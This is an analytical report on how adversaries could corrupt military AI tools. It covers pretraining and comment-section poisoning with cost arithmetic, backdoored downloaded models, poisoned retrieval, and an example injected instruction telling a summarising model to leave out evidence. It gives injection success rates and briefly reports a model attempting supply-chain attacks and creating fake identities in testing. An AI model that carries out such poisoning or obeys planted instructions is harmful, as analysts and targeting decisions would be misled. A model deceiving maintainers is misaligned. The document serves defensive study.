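The 250 documents in that study were already in the training set, but a real attacker has to get them there. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with the US National Security Agency and other allied bodies, describes two cheap methods. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace the pictures, which can cost between $60 and $1,000. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself twice a month at known times, and an attacker who edits pages just before then can get false text into the copy before volunteers remove it. By one estimate, this could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

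Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a broader route, the comment sections under web pages. They found such sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a public web archive. They then inserted invented comments into stored copies, so they posted nothing on live sites, and ran the copies through the programs that developers use to clean training text. The step that extracts text kept 71.9% of the comments, and later filters let through 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

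0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, so an attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 posts. Moderators and login requirements would raise the number, and large AI companies may filter more strictly than the open system that Graf and colleagues examined.

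They also measured how such text affects a model. Their planted comments favoured one of two rivals, for example Boeing over Airbus. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training text, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured name 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean conversations shrank the gap to 2.6 points, though smaller models kept more of the bias.

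A backdoor, by contrast, worked more often in the largest model tested than in the smallest. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a command of the attacker's choosing when the prompt contained a trigger that occurs naturally in one organisation's file names. The largest model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest, which had 600 million parameters. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued it, and their scores on general ability tests stayed within a point of a clean model's.

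The 92.7% figure comes from an experiment in which 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the earlier study. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, success fell to 1.4% in a single training run. The 92.7% figure also favours the attacker by counting a success if any of 32 attempts works. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a success rate of 8% per attempt would be enough to reach it. An attacker whose trigger turns up every day does get many attempts, but one who wants a launcher left out of a particular summary may get only one.

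Fine-tuning on clean examples probably removed the preference for Boeing because that bias affects ordinary answers, which clean examples can correct. It probably left the backdoor in place because a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, and clean examples do not contain the trigger.

These experiments tested language models. A vision model that finds launchers learns mainly from images taken by military sensors, which an enemy cannot add to by commenting on a news site. To corrupt those images, an enemy has to work through the model's suppliers or alter the scenes that the sensors photograph.

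### Components that someone else made

Few organisations train a large model from scratch, and many instead download one from a public repository and fine-tune it for their own task. An attacker can publish an altered copy under a name that closely resembles the original's. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), gives the example of PoisonGPT, an altered language model that a security company made to demonstrate the danger. Planting a backdoor by supplying a whole model is much easier than doing so by planting web pages, because the attacker controls all the training and can check that the backdoor works before releasing the model. Every system built on that model may then inherit the backdoor.

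Buyers can compute a file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, to check that the file is the one its developer published. But a matching hash doesn't show that the developer's version was clean. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also advise buyers to ask suppliers to certify that their training data contains no known compromised material. Procurement law can make these certificates compulsory, but they cover only compromised data that someone has already found.

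Labels are another purchase. A vision model needs people to mark the launchers in thousands of images, and a hostile worker could mark some of them wrongly. Developers often have several people label each image and take the majority view. If three people label each image and an enemy controls 5% of the workforce, the chance that it controls at least two of the three is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

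In a set of 100,000 images, that is about 725. This would be worrying if all of them showed the trigger, but workers usually can't choose which images they receive, and the enemy would also have to get the trigger into the pictures. Hershkovitz suggests that 3–5% of labellers acting together could significantly alter a model. He bases this partly on surveys in which 25–35% of responses from an online labour market looked unreliable, but those responses were mostly careless rather than coordinated, and the surveys did not involve training a model.

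Training programs also rely on free software libraries, many of them maintained by volunteers. Someone who slips code into a library can alter images while the program prepares them, copy the weights, or open a way into the network. This is conventional hacking, and a reviewer can find the malicious code. But AI may reduce the time and patience a person needs to deceive a maintainer. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, reports independent tests in which OpenAI's model tried simulated attacks of this kind and created fake identities.

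Retraining on images from contested areas lets the enemy influence a model without bribing or hacking anyone. In peacetime, the enemy could paint the white stripe on its trucks and never on its launchers. The other side's analysts would photograph the trucks and label them correctly, and the retrained model might learn to treat a stripe as evidence of a truck. When war began, the enemy would move the stripe to its launchers. Auditing the labels wouldn't reveal the attack, because they would all be correct. The effect would probably be weaker than that of a backdoor with false labels, since a striped launcher is still shaped like a launcher. The enemy also couldn't tell whether images of its trucks had ever entered the training set. If engineers record where and when each image was taken, they can limit the damage by retraining without one area's images.

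Allies face a version of this problem when they train a model together but will not share raw imagery. In federated learning, each country trains a copy on its own images and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server. Hershkovitz points out that the server cannot inspect the data behind those changes, so a spy in one country's programme could affect the model every country uses.

### Documents the model reads

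A language model is retrained only now and then, but it may read new documents many times a day. In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches stored passages related to an analyst's question and gives them to the model along with the question. To find them, the software usually converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. In poisoned retrieval, an enemy writes a false document that the software will fetch and the model will use as evidence.

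Suppose an analyst asks whether the 14th Missile Brigade, an invented unit, has left its base. The enemy secretly runs a local news site and has posted there that the brigade held a parade at the base this morning. The software fetches that post, two older reports, and a satellite report from yesterday that describes empty sheds. If the model relies on the post, it may answer that the brigade is probably still there. The enemy can make this answer more likely by using words an analyst is likely to type, and by repeating the story on several sites so that it seems to have several sources.

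The same news page could also carry an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction the attacker hides in something the model reads instead of typing it into the chat. The attacker might instruct the model to leave out the satellite report, and the analyst would then receive a fluent summary that does not mention the empty sheds. A person who found the instruction on the page would see it as a sign of tampering, but analysts ask for summaries so that they do not have to read every page.

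An intelligence service has to read what the enemy writes, because intercepted messages, captured files and local news are much of its raw material. A classified network can therefore take in the enemy's text even if it keeps out the enemy's hackers. If engineers later fine-tune the model on the same documents, as Hershkovitz warns, a temporary error can become part of its weights.

### How often injection works

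AI companies have begun to publish how often their models follow planted instructions. The most useful figures come from Anthropic's tests of Claude and OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report the Claude figures, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports those for GPT-5.6.

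| Model and test | Attacks that worked | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser, attacker adapts, no added safeguards | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 in a web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
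| Three versions of GPT-5.6, instructions in outside content | 2.9–3.8% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions typed into the chat | about 0.05% | TechRepublic |

Newer models resist prompt injection better. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of indirect injection. The fall from 31.5% to 0.5% for Opus 4.8 came from safeguards around the model, so a military version without them could be far easier to attack than the public product. The companies use different tests, so their figures can't be used to rank one company's model against another's.

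An adversary who keeps trying may succeed even if each attempt rarely works. At a success rate of 3.8% per document, 50 independent attempts would give an 85% chance that at least one works. Real attempts are not independent, because an instruction similar to one that failed will probably fail too, and repeated failures may attract attention. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but a true success rate of about 2% could also produce it. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

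The figures also do not cover the false parade story. It contains no instruction, so a model that ignores every planted instruction could still treat it as true. To catch it, the tool would have to distinguish trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones and show the analyst where each claim came from.

### Testing the INSS memorandum

Hershkovitz's April 2026 memorandum is one of the fullest treatments of poisoning as a national security problem. Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the defence ministry's research directorate supported the project behind it. He argues that governments rely on data and models they do not control, so an enemy can corrupt a classified system without breaking into it. A backdoor could lie dormant for years if its trigger is something that appears only in war, such as a pattern on mobilised vehicles. He concludes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical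 vulnerability" and that agencies should assume some will occur.

His evidence is weaker than that conclusion. In an earlier chapter he describes attacks on the training stages of language models as "largely theoretical in deployed LLMs". He presents four cases as real-world incidents, but two are research demonstrations. In one, researchers showed that they could have poisoned Wikipedia and a large image collection. In the other, they corrupted data for a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, and changed the recommended dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%, though no patient received those doses.

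The other two cases happened. In 2016 Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. The attack was crude and public, and it needed no hidden trigger. The Pravda network, a group of more than 180 Russia-linked websites, is closer to what an army should worry about. Investigators found over 1,900 links to its sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz states that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", citing the lack of any warning from ChatGPT and other chatbots when people asked about the network's content. But a chatbot can repeat a false story it has just found through a web search, even if it was not trained on it. To show that the network changed a model's weights, someone would have to find the text in the training data and compare the model with one trained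 without it.

None of the four cases is military. For military systems, Hershkovitz relies on an article that proposes poisoning, a US government risk study and general surveys. He also cites the RAND study by Zhang and colleagues, which is about evasion, not poisoning. His example of a sticker that makes software misread a stop sign is also an evasion attack, since nobody had poisoned the model. He writes that several recent incidents have been traced to state-linked contractors, but he names none of them, and the works he cites there are mainly academic papers on possible attacks.

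The argument about dormant triggers follows from how backdoors work, so it does not depend on those cases. Hu and colleagues have since shown that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data. His practical advice, that agencies should know where their data came from and rehearse what to do when they stop trusting a model, is also sound. The memorandum makes a good case that poisoning is possible and hard to detect, but it does not establish how often states do it.

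### Should the United States poison its rivals' systems?

*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that American agencies should corrupt the data from which Chinese or Russian military models learn, as others fear those rivals will do to the United States. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wrote it in a personal capacity for the Lieber Institute's forum on the law of war at West Point. He proposes corrupting the data in peacetime, before the model reaches the battlefield, so that a drone might, for example, fail to recognise an American vehicle. Conti thinks a compromised engineer inside the rival's programme would be the surest way in, though also the riskiest.

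Conti finds the legal authority in Title 50 of the US Code, which governs covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The president must formally approve such an operation and notify Congress. Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict does not strictly bind a peacetime operation, but wants planners to follow three of its principles anyway. They should aim only at military systems (distinction), avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain (proportionality), and act only for a concrete military advantage (necessity). He also gives up the claim that poisoning would "ensure misidentification" and says only that it may make misidentification more likely.

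Title 50 determines who in Washington may approve the operation, but it cannot make the operation lawful abroad. Conti does not discuss whether secretly altering another state's military software in peacetime would violate that state's sovereignty. Distinction is also hard to guarantee if the attacker poisons shared data. A public image collection that feeds a Chinese targeting model may also feed a hospital's software or an American company's, and the attacker can't choose who downloads it. An insider in a military laboratory could be more selective.

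Proportionality raises a harder problem, because a poisoned weapon can still fire. A drone that no longer recognises American trucks may hit buses instead. Conti admits that corrupted systems could cause physical destruction and that a rival might keep using them. He proposes a trigger so specific that it works only in defined military situations. The experiment by Hu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that this would work, because their backdoor responded to file names that were not in its training data about as often as to those that were. A backdoor triggered by something in ordinary surroundings may therefore activate more widely than its designer intended, although Souly and colleagues found that their models usually did not respond to phrases that only resembled the trigger.

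Conti discusses retaliation more fully than any other objection. He writes that the United States is particularly vulnerable because its military and related systems use open, commercial and foreign data. An American campaign would give rivals a reason, and perhaps a method, to do the same. If a rival's corrupted model caused civilian deaths, the rival could blame Washington and be partly right.

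Conti presents the idea as a way to weaken an opponent without open escalation, but that depends on the opponent not finding out. A government that discovered a backdoor in its targeting software would not know when Washington meant to use it. It might suspect its missile-warning software too, and in a crisis it could decide to act before those systems failed. The attacker could also seldom test the backdoor in the rival's finished system, so a commander who counted on it would be relying on an untested weapon. The proposal seems stronger as a warning about what other states may attempt than as a plan.

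### The public record

No publicly documented case shows a state poisoning a military model, planting a backdoor in one, or altering its output through prompt injection. Hershkovitz offers no such case, and Conti describes only an operation he would like to see. He calls placing agents in a rival's AI programme "not hypothetical" on the grounds that China produces many AI researchers and that most of those who take doctorates in the United States stay there. Those facts show an opportunity for spies, but not that anyone has used it.

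We can't judge how often states try such attacks from the lack of public reports, because secrecy makes them hard to verify, just as it does claims about decoys. A backdoor designed to activate only in a war also gives no wrong answers to investigate until then.

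## How can an adversary exploit the people who act on the tool's output?

A person still approves every strike that a tool like Maven helps to plan, so an enemy has to mislead both the software and the person reviewing its output. Suppose an attack makes the tool show a false target with probability *p*, and the reviewer accepts that target with probability *a*. The attack then succeeds with probability *pa*. If reviewers accept 90% of false targets, an attack that fools the software only 10% of the time succeeds 9% of the time. That is twice as often as an attack that fools the software 90% of the time when reviewers accept only 5% of false targets, which succeeds 4.5% of the time.

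Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, helps an enemy who has planted an error. The opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good, is called algorithm aversion, and it helps an enemy who wants the other side to stop using its tool.

### Counting on the operator to accept an error

An analyst who has confirmed 500 correct detections in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a tool may therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining errors, including any that an enemy has planted.

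Language models may add to the problem. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates can make operators defer too readily. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report by Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that these models sometimes produce made-up justifications that match what the user expects, and that these can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. An enemy could exploit this by planting a launcher in a valley where the other side already expects one.

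Operators can accept a fatal error without any enemy involvement. In 2003, two accidents with the American Patriot air-defence missile killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to failures in the software that tracks aircraft and tells friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

### Flooding the staff with alerts

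Suppose a staff receives 1,000 target nominations a day and needs ten minutes to check each one properly. That takes 10,000 minutes, enough to keep seven reviewers busy around the clock. If the enemy uses decoys and false reports to add 3,000 plausible nominations a day, the staff needs 28 reviewers. With only seven, it must either cut the average check to two and a half minutes or leave about 3,000 nominations unchecked each day.

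The false alerts have to be plausible enough to take time to review. If a reviewer could dismiss each one in ten seconds, all 3,000 would take about eight hours, or a third of a day at one post staffed around the clock. A force can also flood itself with data by accident. Probasco and colleagues note that one platform may fill the data stream with readings from a single sensor, which leads people and computers to rely too much on that sensor.

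### How much time does a reviewer have?

The 1,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign work out at one every 86 seconds. That is the average interval between targets for the whole command, not the time one officer had to consider each. If *R* reviewers are on duty around the clock and each nomination goes to one of them, the average time available for each of *N* nominations is

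86,400 × *R* / *N* seconds.

| Reviewers on duty | 1,000 nominations a day | 5,000 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 29 minutes |

The second column of times uses a daily figure that Kane and Chaudhry take from the book *Project Maven*. The number of people who reviewed targets in the Iran campaign is not public, so outsiders can't tell which row applies. The count of targets struck also leaves out nominations that reviewers spent time on and rejected. But planners build much of a target list before a war, so some reviews may have happened months earlier. Even then, someone has to check that the target has not changed.

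Claims about review times in other wars need similar care. Kahn and colleagues think early reports were probably wrong to suggest that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve targets from Lavender, a tool that searches databases of suspected combatants in Gaza. They attribute how Israel used the tool to the level of confidence its commanders chose to accept.

### Staying below the threshold

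A commander may set rules for alerts in addition to the detector's own confidence threshold, such as an alert whenever ten or more military vehicles travel together. An enemy who knows that rule can move 60 vehicles in seven convoys of eight or nine without triggering it. The enemy might learn the rule from a leak, or infer it by noticing which convoys attract a drone. Inferring it is slow, since a convoy may escape attention for many other reasons. Splitting the convoy also makes the move take longer, which gives the other side more chances to see it.

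This method exploits errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research on aviation and monitoring tasks has found that users overlook problems an automated system does not flag. Those systems did not use AI, but an analyst working through a queue of alerts from an AI system has the same reason not to look elsewhere.

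Random checks offer some protection. If the enemy moves 100 small convoys and analysts inspect 2% of the convoys that triggered no alert, the analysts have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of inspecting at least one of the enemy's. A single small convoy may look innocent, so the analysts would also need to add up movements over several days. Lowering the threshold would catch more convoys, but it would also produce more alerts, and the enemy may already be trying to flood the staff with them.

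### Making operators give up on the tool

An enemy may sometimes want the other side to notice an error. Suppose a tool finds 90 of 100 launchers, while analysts working without it find 50 in the same time. The enemy hides five more launchers from the tool and publishes a video of a missile hitting a wooden dummy. The tool still finds 85, but if the operators stop using it, they find only 50. They then miss another 35 launchers because they abandoned the tool, seven times the five that the enemy hid.

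Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted an AI system less after it had failed, even if it was normally reliable. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose trust depended partly on how effective they thought a system was. The survey measured stated attitudes, so it can't show how quickly officers would abandon a tool after a bad strike.

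Rejecting correct output can be as deadly as accepting incorrect output. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

It can still make sense for commanders to stop using a tool for one task if the enemy has found a deception that works repeatedly. To decide, they need to know how often the tool errs in each area and on each kind of target, which they cannot learn from one widely shared video.

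### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify ten aircraft each as friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds per picture, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. After advice from the algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

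This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, but switching was not always a mistake, since the advice could be right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own judgement.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials with correct advice, where that mistake was impossible. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. These figures are more relevant to an attack,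 because the enemy chooses when the advice is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues also classed about 45% of trials in both groups as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably much too high, since the counts seem to include people whose first answer already agreed with the correct advice. Their more useful finding is that cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if its errors are accidental. However, a model with a backdoor can pass its tests, which would make operators more likely to trust its output when the trigger appears.

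*Black Box Warfare* (2026), summarised in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), used a replica of a real targeting tool in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the tool. The gap was largest when they expected high collateral damage and disappeared when they received more detailed information. He found no automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study. The experiments measured willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to spot a false target. If an enemy had planted the underlying reports, the extra detail could make a false target more convincing.

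Australian trainee officers largely ignored AI labels in a 2024 test by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, described in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* The 81 trainees watched clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels on objects such as a rifle or a camera, some had wrong labels, and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference, although a study of this size could have missed a moderate effect. The trainees could see the stranger for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong.

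A civilian experiment shows why an interface that works well in normal use may work badly under attack. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. The table shows how participants responded to it with the plainest and richest interfaces.

| Interface | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Handled the advice correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
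| Plainest | 67.8% | 43.8% | 62% |
| Richest | 77.4% | 35.4% | 67% |

The richer interface did better in the last column, which weights the other two by how often the advice was right or wrong. But an enemy who has planted an error cares only about wrong advice, which participants accepted 65% of the time with the richer interface and 56% of the time with the plainer one.

Explanations do not always make people easier to mislead. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants moved towards a language model's guess without becoming more accurate overall. But those who also saw arguments did better when the guess was wrong. An explanation may help most when it gives people something they can check.

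Participants in these experiments did not face an adversary. A real enemy would choose the errors that people are least likely to notice and reuse the ones that worked, so the acceptance rates may underestimate how often people would accept errors in a deliberate attack. But trained analysts with more than ten seconds and a second source might accept far fewer of them.

### CSET's advice to commanders

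Probasco and colleagues propose that commanders ask three questions before relying on a decision tool. The first is whether the tool's purpose is clear and limited, because a model may fail in conditions unlike its training data. The second is whether the data supports the conclusion, since friendly units report unevenly and some enemies are skilled at deception. The third is how people and the machine perform together, given human biases and the pressure on a smaller staff to "do more with less".

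The report recommends that commanders set the time, place and conditions for using a tool, and be ready to withdraw it when those conditions change. The US Navy already does something similar with its Close-in Weapons System, a ship's gun that fires autonomously only under strict conditions. Operators should train on the tool's limits and, if they take part in lethal operations, pass an exam. Units should be certified regularly, appoint an officer responsible for AI, and keep records of the tool's flaws and users' mistakes.

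Most of this advice concerns accidents, and deception is only one of several data problems in the report, but much of the advice would also help against an enemy. A commander who has set conditions in advance for using the tool can suspend it in one area without abandoning it everywhere, and incident records may show that errors cluster around one enemy unit. Certification would help less if evaluators tested operators only on routine cases, because an operator can do well on those and still accept a false one that an enemy has chosen carefully.

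### Will a human in the loop catch the manipulation?

Requiring a human to approve each strike, a common answer to concerns about military AI, is a real safeguard if the reviewer has independent information, enough time, suitable training and the authority to refuse.

Reviewers most need information that is independent of the tool. A printed patch that fools a detector usually doesn't fool an analyst who looks at the same picture. But a good decoy may fool both, and a reviewer who reads only the tool's summary can't discover that the summary left out a satellite report. Adding reviewers does not make up for a lack of independent information. If two people each accept 20% of false targets and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept a given false target only 4% of the time, but the rate could be close to 20% if they rely on the same false evidence. In the Minab school case, a reviewer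 who checked the target against the same outdated record would have found nothing wrong.

The reviewer also needs time to use the information. A fresh drone image helps little if it takes 20 minutes to arrive and the reviewer has only five. A force can make sure reviewers have enough time by limiting how many nominations each one receives, though it will then strike fewer targets a day.

The West Point results suggest that training may help, although cadets differ from civilians in other ways. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, concludes that doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into an organisation or reduce it. Mishaps remain possible under stress. Training also has to avoid replacing too much trust in the tool with too little. The Australian trainees knew that the labels could be wrong,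 and they seem to have ignored the correct ones as well. Practice on a mix of true and planted detections, with feedback on both, would probably teach more than a general warning.

A reviewer's authority to reject the tool's output depends on the commander. A reviewer who must justify rejections but not approvals has a reason to approve. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, errors will follow even if no individual operator is biased.

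Even when all four conditions hold, approval protects mainly against false targets. The reviewer sees only what the tool has nominated, so a launcher that the tool missed never comes up for review. To find it, someone has to search the original imagery and reports without waiting for an alert.

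## What is classified about a military AI system, and why?

An enemy who knows that a tool like Maven misses launchers under fresh snow can wait for snow before moving them. Armed forces keep such facts secret through security classification, the legal system that restricts information according to the damage its disclosure would do to national security. In the United States, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), still in force in 2026, sets the rules.

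### Who may classify, and at what level

An official may mark information Confidential if a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify the information, it stays unclassified, and if there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies. This decision is called original classification, and only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with written authority can make it.

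The information must also fall into one of eight categories. One covers military plans, weapons systems and operations. Another covers the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems that matter to national security, so it includes both what a detector can find and what it misses.

Information can be classified only if the government owns it, controls it, or had someone produce it. The weights of a public OpenAI chatbot would not normally qualify, but those of a version the Pentagon has tuned on its own reports could. Officials cannot classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security, which helps explain why so much work on adversarial examples and poisoning is public.

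A person may read classified information only if an agency has approved them after a background check, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for their work. An officer with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to read about a detector he does not use. When information faces an exceptional threat and the normal rules are not enough, a few senior officials can create a special access programme, which limits the information to a small group. Intelligence agencies similarly divide their secrets into compartments, so two people with the same level of clearance may be able to read different things.

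Other countries classify information differently. Britain abolished its Confidential level in 2014 and now has three levels: Official, Secret and Top Secret. Nearly everything a British civil servant writes is at least Official, whereas most American government information has no classification. The British levels take into account how capable the likely attacker is as well as the harm a leak would do. When Britain shares a Secret image with the United States, American officials must protect it at least as well as Britain requires, and under the White House order, leaking it is presumed to cause damage. A detector trained on images from several allies therefore involves several countries' secrecy rules.

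### What an enemy would gain from each part

| Part of the system | What an enemy would learn | What the enemy could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which objects and activities the force looks for | Hide those first |
| Training data | What the sensors can see, where they look, and what the model has never seen | Choose a disguise that the data lacks |
| Weights | How any change to an input alters the output | Design and test deceptions in private |
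| Thresholds | How strong a signal triggers an alert | Stay just below it |
| Test results | Where and when the tool is least accurate | Choose that weather, terrain or range |
| Known failures | A deception that already works | Repeat it |

These parts differ in how much skill an enemy needs to exploit them. Using stolen weights takes engineers, computers and time, but any driver who knows that the detector misses launchers parked under bridges can park there. A system's purpose is the hardest part to hide. Palantir demonstrates Maven in public, and a contractor would struggle to hire staff or win orders without describing what its product is for.

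The secrets also last for different lengths of time. An official who classifies something must set a date or event on which the classification ends. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is 25, but a force may replace a model within months. A rule that released test results when a model is retired would fit the order, since retirement is an event. But it would carry some risk, because attacks often transfer between models, and a successor trained on much of the same imagery may have the same weakness.

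Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, inefficiency or an administrative error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. This ban is hard to apply to AI test results. Suppose a detector cost $200 million and finds only 40% of launchers in forests. The detection rate would help an enemy and embarrass whoever bought the detector. An official may classify the rate for the first reason but not the second, and outsiders cannot tell which reason the official acted on. People who are allowed to see the information can challenge its classification and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies.

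### When harmless facts add up

Officials can classify a collection of reports, even though each report remains unclassified, if the reports together reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone and that connection meets the usual tests for damage. This is called classification by compilation. For example, 12 unclassified test reports might each give a detector's accuracy at one site on one day. Someone who reads all 12 alongside weather records could work out that accuracy drops sharply in snow.

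A language model can produce a compilation whenever an analyst asks a question. If it summarises a Secret report, the analyst must copy the report's markings onto the summary. This is called derivative classification, and anyone who restates classified information must do it, without needing special authority. But if the model combines 12 unclassified reports into a sensitive conclusion, there are no markings to copy. An employee who believes the conclusion needs protection must guard it and send it to an agency with the authority to classify it, which has 30 days to decide. This procedure is better suited to occasional cases than to the output of a tool with more than 100,000 users.

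### What a classification guide does

Most engineers lack the authority to classify information, and they cannot ask a senior official about every file. A security classification guide settles these questions in advance by listing facts about a programme, with the classification level, reason and duration for each. A guide for a hypothetical launcher detector might leave its existence unclassified, mark its overall accuracy Confidential, and mark its accuracy against each type of launcher Secret. Without a guide, one engineer might treat the detector's threshold as classified while another emails it to a supplier.

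The Pentagon has a manual on how to write these guides, first issued in 1999. *Pentagon Manual Urges Precision in Classifying Information*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes the 2013 edition, which included a long series of questions to help officials identify exactly which details gave the United States an advantage. FAS found that the Pentagon was less precise in practice. For example, the manual advised against classifying most intelligence budgets, but the Pentagon classified them anyway. The Department of Defense (2025) replaced the 2013 edition in January 2025.

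### The 2020 audit

Project Maven has had a classification guide since 2017. In 2018 Congress told the Pentagon to write classification guidance for all its AI work, and the job went to the new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In June 2020, the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data and Technology* found that the Center had not finished the guidance. It recommended that the Center produce a guide so that projects would protect their data consistently.

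An Army engineer told the auditors that the lack of a guide was his project's biggest governance problem. He could not tell when public information he used to build a model became defence data that needed protection. The auditors offered a list of facts that might need protecting, taken from the Pentagon's general manual, but the list suited missiles better than software. It included burn rate, payload and failure rate but not training data, weights or thresholds, though the auditors said it was incomplete.

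In his comments on the audit, the director of the Army's AI task force addressed learned systems more directly, warning that hackers could reverse-engineer a model to find its vulnerabilities and recover aspects of the data behind it. He also argued that one policy could not suit both a university research project and a system in combat.

The auditors found that four military organisations and two contractors did not consistently enforce strong passwords, check their networks for unusual activity, scan for viruses, or control physical access. Such weaknesses can let a thief steal a file even if it is marked Secret.

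The Center only partly accepted the recommendation. It was writing a guide, but only for data it produced or modified, and it would follow other organisations' rules for data it borrowed. The auditors wanted a baseline for the whole department, so they listed the recommendation as unresolved.

An undated status page from DoD OIG shows three of the audit's 34 recommendations still open, all concerning ordinary security: strong passwords and multifactor logins, network monitoring, and locks on data centres and server racks. The recommendation for a guide is not among them. The watchdog closes a recommendation only after verifying that the department has taken the agreed action, so it presumably accepted some remedy, but the page gives no details. In February 2024 the Center's successor was still drafting a guide for large language models, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification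 guide’ for large language models* (2024). Public sources do not make clear whether that office ever issued it. Individual programmes can also write their own guides, as DARPA has for SABER.

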